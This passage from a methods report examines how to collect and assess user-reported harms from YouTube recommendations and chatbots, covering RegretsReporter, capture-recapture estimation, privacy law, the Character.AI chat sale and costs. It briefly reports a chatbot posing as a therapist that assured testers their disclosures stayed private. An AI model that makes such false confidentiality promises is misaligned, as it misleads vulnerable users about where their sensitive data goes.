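In 2020, Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting regretted videos. The extension also recorded how many videos each volunteer watched and whether the volunteer reached them through a recommendation, a search or another route. Mozilla could therefore calculate the share of watched videos that volunteers reported regretting, which it could not do from the stories alone.

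Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) counted 3,362 reports by the end of May 2021, sent by 1,662 of the 37,380 people who installed the extension. The other volunteers were still useful because their viewing counted towards total viewing. Recommended videos accounted for 71% of the reports, but they might have done so even if they were no worse than other videos, because YouTube has said that recommendations drive about 70% of viewing time.

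The rates are more informative:

| Group of videos | Reports per 10,000 videos watched |
| --- | --- |
| Found by searching | 9.6 |
| Recommended by YouTube | 13.9 |
| Watched in mainly English-speaking countries | 11.0 |
| Watched in other countries | 17.5 |

Volunteers reported recommended videos over 40% more often than videos they had searched for. Mozilla could not have learned this from the 2019 stories, however many it had collected.

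The rates don't show why they differ. People who search for a video know better what to expect, so they may regret it less even when it is just as harmful. Volunteers outside English-speaking countries may also have been more willing to report. If they were about 1.6 times as likely to report the same bad experience, that alone would explain the gap between countries. Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences in reporting could be responsible.

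The absolute rates also depend on which viewing Mozilla counted. It stopped counting people's viewing if they went 56 days without sending a report, reasoning that they were no longer taking part. This is reasonable, but it removes videos from the denominator, which makes the rates higher than if all viewing counted.

Ricks and McCrosky's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) reports an experiment that used data from 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's own controls stopped unwanted recommendations. The volunteers used an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*). Clicking the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested" message, a request to stop recommending the channel, or a request to remove the video from the viewing history, depending on the volunteer's group. In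 a control group, the button did nothing.

The control group showed what YouTube would have recommended anyway, so the researchers could measure what each option changed. 9to5Google reports that blocking a channel and removing a video from the history worked best and that "not interested" had the least effect, but the researchers considered none of the options effective. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, and that Mozilla had misunderstood how its systems work. The experiment tested the controls, so it still didn't show whether recommendations caused the harms that people had described in 2019.

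A similar extension for chatbots could count conversations and let people report the ones they regretted. Outsiders could then compare products without relying on the companies' figures.

### When coders disagree with the people affected

RegretsReporter also allows a rough comparison between people's own judgements and those of outsiders. Mozilla let volunteers decide what they regretted. Research assistants then assessed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's Community Guidelines and estimated that only 12.2% of the reported videos shouldn't be on YouTube or shouldn't be recommended.

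If Mozilla had kept only reports of videos that seemed to break YouTube's rules, it would have discarded about seven out of eight reports. Some of these were probably trivial, since volunteers also complained about videos they merely disagreed with, but others may have described harms the rules don't cover. One volunteer who mostly watched wilderness survival videos kept getting recommendations for extreme right-wing channels. Mozilla points out that such harm may come from what YouTube shows someone over time, which a coder can't see by watching one video.

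The hospital survey found much closer agreement. *Questions Used to Elicit Patient-Reported Adverse Events* shows that physicians accepted 845 of 1,011 patient reports (84%) as harm from medical care. They rejected 98 for lack of evidence and attributed 68 to the patient's underlying illness. They accepted 87% of the reports from questions about specific symptoms, but only 5 of the 54 from a question about return visits to hospital.

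The two studies used very different standards. Physicians judged whether medical care had caused an event, while Mozilla's assistants judged whether a video broke a company's rules. An expert's rejection is therefore more informative when the expert has to give a reason. Somebody can check a claim that the illness caused the event, and a report rejected because it fits none of the existing categories may be worth reading again.

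Neither study tests self-interpretation as SenseMaker uses it, because nobody in either study marked a story on a scale. A better test would have storytellers, experts and a language model answer the same signifier questions about the same stories, then ask the storytellers to explain the largest differences between the answers.

### Estimating what every channel misses

Testing two channels against lists of known problems, as the WEB-RADR project did, can't show how many unknown problems both have missed. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate that number from the overlap between the problems each channel finds. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish there are. They catch and mark some, release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

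Suppose a reporting form finds 40 kinds of harm from a chatbot, a collection of stories finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The stories included 12 of the form's 40 harms, or 30%. If they also included 30% of all the harms that exist, the total is 100, because the stories contained 30 harms. Together, the two channels collected 58 different harms (40 + 30 − 12), so they missed about 42.

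Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. If there were 100 harms and the channels worked independently, the overlap would usually be between 8 and 16, giving estimates from 150 down to 75.

Dependence between the channels is a bigger problem. The calculation assumes that a harm on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, both channels will tend to find the conspicuous harms. Suppose there are really 200 kinds of harm, 50 of them conspicuous and 150 quiet:

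| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms that exist | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Found by the form | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by the stories | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Found by both | 12 | about 1 | about 13 |

The form and the stories detect harms independently within each column, but the overlap comes almost entirely from the conspicuous harms. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 13, or about 92, less than half the true total. A newspaper article that prompted people to describe the same harm through both channels would also lower the estimate.

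Dependence between channels can also make the estimate too high. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, while relatives notice missed dinners and lost jobs. If 40 harms were found in the logs and 30 in relatives' reports, with only 4 in both, the estimate would be 300, which could be far too high. Harms that could not be detected through either channel, such as a small bias visible only in a comparison between groups, would also distort the estimate, and the overlap would not reveal the distortion.

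Researchers also have to decide when two reports describe the same kind of harm. If "isolation" on the form and "cancelled plans" in the stories are the same harm but researchers count them separately, they undercount the overlap. Missing 4 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 10 of the harms reported only on the form turned out not to be real, the estimate would fall to 30 × 30 / 12, or 75.

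Matching individual incidents is less subjective, but it requires names, dates or other details. Nobody can estimate the overlap between the Haitian stories and the UN's formal allegations without establishing which of them describe the same events.

A third channel would help researchers detect dependence between pairs of channels, but it would not reveal harms that all three miss. Researchers should choose channels that are likely to miss harms for different reasons, such as stories from users, reports from relatives and doctors' notes. The lists are useful even if the estimate of the total proves unreliable. In the original example, 28 harms appeared only in the form and 18 only in the stories. Investigators can check how many of those 18 are real and whether any would have justified the cost of collecting the stories.

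## Privacy and cost

The names, dates and places that help researchers match reports of the same event can also let a neighbour work out who told a story. Deleting these details protects people but makes their accounts harder to check, and checking is already one of the more expensive parts of the work.

### Why removing the name isn't enough

Suppose Ruth, a 34-year-old optician in a town of 20,000 people, tells a research team that she was about to go out one Friday but stayed in with a chatbot instead. She says she was lucky, because the restaurant where her friends were eating caught fire that night. The team deletes her name and publishes the rest.

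A town of that size has about 250 people aged 34, roughly half of them women. It might have eight opticians, so Ruth is probably the only 34-year-old woman among them. The fire confirms that it is her, because the local paper printed the date and everybody at the dinner remembers that she was missing. They now know that she preferred the chatbot's company to theirs.

The team could have written "a woman in her thirties who works in health care" and left out the fire. Those changes would have lost little here, but a team looking for an unfamiliar harm can't always tell which details matter. If a chatbot were giving opticians dangerous advice, Ruth's job would be the most important detail in her story. A safer approach is to let only a few people read the full text and publish a vaguer version.

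Answers to background questions can also identify people. Only 15 of the 2,191 people in the Haiti study were widowed, an average of about two in each of the eight groups of locations. If the team had published each person's answers, someone who had watched a widow give an interview at a bus stop could have had a good chance of finding her answers.

### People who never agreed

User stories can reveal private information about people other than those who write them. For example, Ruth's sister might write, "My sister went on antidepressants after her divorce, and she hasn't been to dinner since March." Ruth may have told nobody else about the antidepressants. Her sister can agree to share her own observations, but can't consent on Ruth's behalf. Leaving out Ruth's name does little to protect her if her sister signs the story, because people who know the sister may recognize Ruth.

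Asking Ruth for permission has risks too. She would learn that her sister had written about her, and might stop confiding in the one person who had noticed a change. Someone with paranoid delusions might take the request as proof that their family was plotting against them.

The Haiti team faced a similar problem with adolescents. Vahedi and colleagues explain that the team did not ask parents for consent, partly because asking could have led to conflict or abuse if the parents didn't know about a sexual relationship. Instead, the team treated the adolescents as mature enough to decide for themselves.

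Second-hand reports are worth accepting because relatives notice things that users don't, but forms could ask for less personal information. The Human Line Project's form for relatives began with a box for a name, then asked for the affected person's exact age and country. An age range would usually be enough. A collector could also publish only totals and paraphrases from these reports, since the people described had no chance to object.

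### What collectors do in practice

Guijt and colleagues describe anonymity as the norm in SenseMaker studies, though participants should be free to choose how much of their identity to share. In Haiti, research assistants asked people not to use anyone's real name and recorded no identifying details. They uploaded the completed surveys to a secure server, then permanently deleted them from the tablets. Deleting them protects people if somebody steals a tablet, but not if somebody breaks into the server. The stories were also recorded as audio, so a neighbour who heard one might recognise the speaker's voice.

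The Human Line Project removed identifying details before it sent its reports to King's College London. Morrin and colleagues mention only direct identifiers, such as names, in their abstract, but they write in their methods section that the project removed all direct and indirect identifiers. That can't be literally true, because the researchers still had most people's ages and locations, which are indirect identifiers. The team doesn't publish the free text, but other researchers can apply for the coded data.

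Its published tables include some groups of one, such as the only second-hand report from Africa. Such an entry reveals very little by itself. The Danish researchers who searched psychiatric notes were stricter and gave no exact numbers for groups of fewer than five patients.

VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, is much more open. Anyone can download individual reports, which include coded symptoms and the patient's age and sex, but not their name. Dai and colleagues could therefore test their methods on the myocarditis reports without special access. However, a relative or colleague who already knows about a patient's unusual reaction may recognise the report and learn something new from it.

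Anthropic's Clio instead protects people by discarding small clusters of conversations, which can also hide a rare harm.

### Health data in the EU and UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any living person who could be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use. The UK has kept a very similar law. Ruth's story is therefore still personal data if the team deletes her name, or if it replaces her name with a code and keeps the list that links the two.

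Both laws give extra protection to information about health, including mental health. A collector can use it only under certain exceptions. For a first-hand story, the obvious exception is the storyteller's explicit consent. For the sister's report, the collector would need a different one, most likely scientific research or the public interest in public health. Both of these exceptions require a basis in law and safeguards for the people concerned. A university with an ethics committee can usually meet these requirements, but a small support group may find it difficult.

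Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to a man's Reddit post about his own breakdown, but not to his partner's post about him.

A collector that obtains information about Ruth from her sister must also normally tell Ruth within a month. It might be exempt if telling her would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but it must then protect her interests in other ways. In the UK, researchers can't rely on the research rules if their work is likely to cause somebody substantial damage or distress.

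A user's story that mentions antidepressants contains health information, though one that mentions only a missed dinner may not. A team that asks open questions can't know in advance what people will write, so it should plan for health data from the start. If the team uses an AI company's language model to categorize the stories, it remains responsible for them and needs a contract limiting what the company can do with the text.

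### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets for sale included users' private conversations. A chatbot posing as a therapist had told testers from two consumer groups that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

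The chats of 2.1 million minors on Character.AI were up for auction (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). An early version of the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without users' further consent, and the seller's privacy promises would have ended once the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

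Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts. Character.AI's own statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says that users' information will move with the app so that they can keep their chat histories, and that no accounts or data of under-18s will be transferred.

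As of 5 December 2026, the sale was not final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

If the court approves these terms, children will be better protected than the attorneys general feared. However, the company doesn't explain in its statement what will happen to the children's chats, or whether the objections affected the terms. Adults' chats will go to an owner they didn't choose. Jones also argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect or use. Leaving the children's chats out of the sale won't remove whatever the models learned from them.

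A charity or research group that collects stories can run out of money. It should delete recordings and full texts as soon as it no longer needs them, and agree in advance which institution would take over the rest and keep the same promises. Otherwise, people who trusted one organisation with their stories could find that another has them.

### Setting up a collection

Guijt and colleagues estimate that a SenseMaker study takes four to eight months if the team designs new questions, and one to two months if it adapts or copies an existing set. The largest expenses are workshops, interviewers and outside experts. Organisations also need a software licence, which they can buy for general use or for a single study.

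Beginners will probably need to pay for help. Guijt and colleagues warn that their guide is no substitute for working on at least one or two studies from start to finish. Cognitive Edge's *SenseMaker FastLaunch* (2021) offers a package that includes a consultant and covers up to 3,000 entries and a team of up to five, usually for about three months.

The Cynefin Company also sells a ready-made set of questions about AI. Its *QuickSense* page lists prices from £950 for three months. A custom report costs another £2,000, and taking the results back to respondents and analysing their comments costs £5,000. Both extras require the advanced version. The product is meant to help organisations promote AI to their staff and customers, so a team looking for harms would probably need to write its own questions.

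### Collecting and interpreting the reports

In Haiti, 12 research assistants collected the 2,541 stories, about 212 each, after four days of training and a pilot with 54 people. If 12 people in the UK collected as many stories by working 40 days each at £120 a day, their wages would come to about £57,600, or £23 per story. This rough estimate leaves out training, travel and supervision. The Haitian stories also contained over 60 hours of speech, which somebody had to transcribe and translate into English.

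Some ways of collecting stories cost more than others. The Triple-S water project paid about €166 for each story from its conference video booth. A web form costs almost nothing per report, but someone then has to interpret the reports.

In the Human Line study, two clinicians independently judged about 50 features of each of the 185 reports, making roughly 18,000 judgements. If each clinician spent 15 minutes on a report at £60 an hour, the coding would have cost about £5,500, or £30 per report, excluding the third rater's time.

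A language model is far cheaper. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) that it reads and $5 per million that it writes. If it reads 2,000 tokens for each story, including instructions, and writes 300, coding all 2,541 Haitian stories would cost about $9. With a model ten times as expensive, it would cost about $90. Clio's actual cost per conversation in 2024 was lower than either estimate's cost per story, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

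Coding is therefore no longer a good reason to keep a collection small. People still have to check a sample of the model's work and read the stories that don't fit any category. NCVO's *Creating an evaluation budget*, a guide for British charities, puts consultants' fees at £300 to £900 a day. Reading 2,000 short stories at two minutes each takes about nine days, so it would cost roughly £2,700 to £8,100.

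Official schemes handle far more reports. The FDA's seven databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the main drug database alone received over two million reports in 2025. The running cost was therefore less than $19 per report, though this probably excludes much of the time experts spend assessing reports.

Companies already have their users' conversations, so their main expense is reviewing the ones their classifiers flag. If reviewers take five minutes per conversation, the 1,090 flagged in the earlier example would take about 90 hours. A company with a thousand times as many flagged conversations would need over 50 full-time reviewers to get through them in a year.

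### Following up

*Methodological reflections on the use of SenseMaker® for Impact M&E* (Van Hemelrijck and Goh, 2015) describes a pilot on climate change in Vietnam. Interviewers collected 500 stories from farmers on paper in April 2015, and the team telephoned 100 selected farmers in July and August. At NCVO's rates, a consultant who did four of these phone interviews a day would cost £75 to £225 per interview.

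The team could do this only because it knew how to reach the farmers. The King's researchers had no way to ask the people in the Human Line reports for missing dates. As a compromise, a separate organisation could keep the contact details and pass on questions, so the researchers never see the names.

Follow-up may not uncover new problems. The Vietnamese pilot mostly confirmed problems that were already known, although it changed the team's view of which ones mattered most to farmers. Van Hemelrijck and Goh suggest that biased sampling may have contributed, and that one round of stories wasn't enough to reveal new patterns. More rounds would mean paying for collection and interpretation again.

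| Method | Set-up | Collection | Interpretation | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories with interviewers | 4–8 months for new questions | £23 per story (estimate) | £2,700–£8,100 to read 2,000 stories (estimate) | £75–£225 per interview (estimate) |
| Volunteered reports, coded by clinicians | A web form and publicity | Almost nothing per report | £30 per report (estimate) | Impossible without contact details |
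| Official side-effect scheme | Databases, staff and usually legislation | Under $19 per report to run the FDA's databases | Expert assessment, mostly extra | Separate studies |
| Product logs | Software to search existing records | Almost nothing per conversation | 5 minutes per flagged conversation (estimate) | The company can contact the user |

### The price of finding one relevant story

Cost per story is a poor guide to value, because most stories won't be about a new harm. Here is an estimated budget for collecting 2,000 stories online from randomly chosen chatbot users, with consultants at £500 a day:

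| Item | Assumption | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-up | 40 days to design and test the questions | £20,000 |
| Collection | £5 for each participant | £10,000 |
| Interpretation | 9 days of reading | £4,500 |
| Follow-up | 50 interviews, four a day | £6,250 |
| Total, before the software licence | | £40,750 |

Each story costs about £20. For a harm that affects 1 in 100 users, each relevant story costs about £2,000, assuming everyone affected chooses to describe the harm. That may be reasonable for a harm like Ruth's. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, each relevant story costs over £200,000, so an open reporting form would be much better value.

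### Who pays for independent collection

Foundation grants usually cover a fixed period, which suits a study with an end date but not a reporting channel that has to stay open for years. Publishing the results is a further expense, which the International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, puts at $10,000 to $60,000 for a large evaluation. The work often continues for six months to a year after the final data collection, and the grant may have run out by then.

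Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check whether Uber had underpaid them. It received praise but no longer exists. DriversSeat, which collected data from gig workers, later became FairFare, but it is unclear whether anyone used the data DriversSeat collected. FairFare helped drivers organise and directly affected legislation, so independent collection can work when a project survives.

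AI companies have the money, but a company that funds a collector directly can stop paying when it dislikes the results. A compulsory levy would be safer. Drug companies already pay fees that help fund the British and American drug regulators. If an independent collector in the UK needed £800,000 a year for ten staff and running costs, that would be less than 3p a year per user, spread over 30 million chatbot users. The law would need to fix the levy in advance, give companies no say in appointments, and let the collector publish without their approval.

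An endowment would avoid annual funding decisions. At a return of 4% a year, generating £800,000 annually would require £20 million, which is a lot for a foundation to commit to an unproven method.

Funding from people who campaign against AI companies, or sue them, would create the opposite pressure. In the Human Line study, the project received no fee for its data, and no payment depended on the findings. Two of the King's researchers had OpenAI funding for other mental health research, but OpenAI had no role in the study. Dai and colleagues also disclose support from Google and Apple for one co-author, and from Mozilla and the MacArthur Foundation for another. Disclosure lets readers judge these ties, but it doesn't protect a collector from pressure when its next grant depends on its findings.
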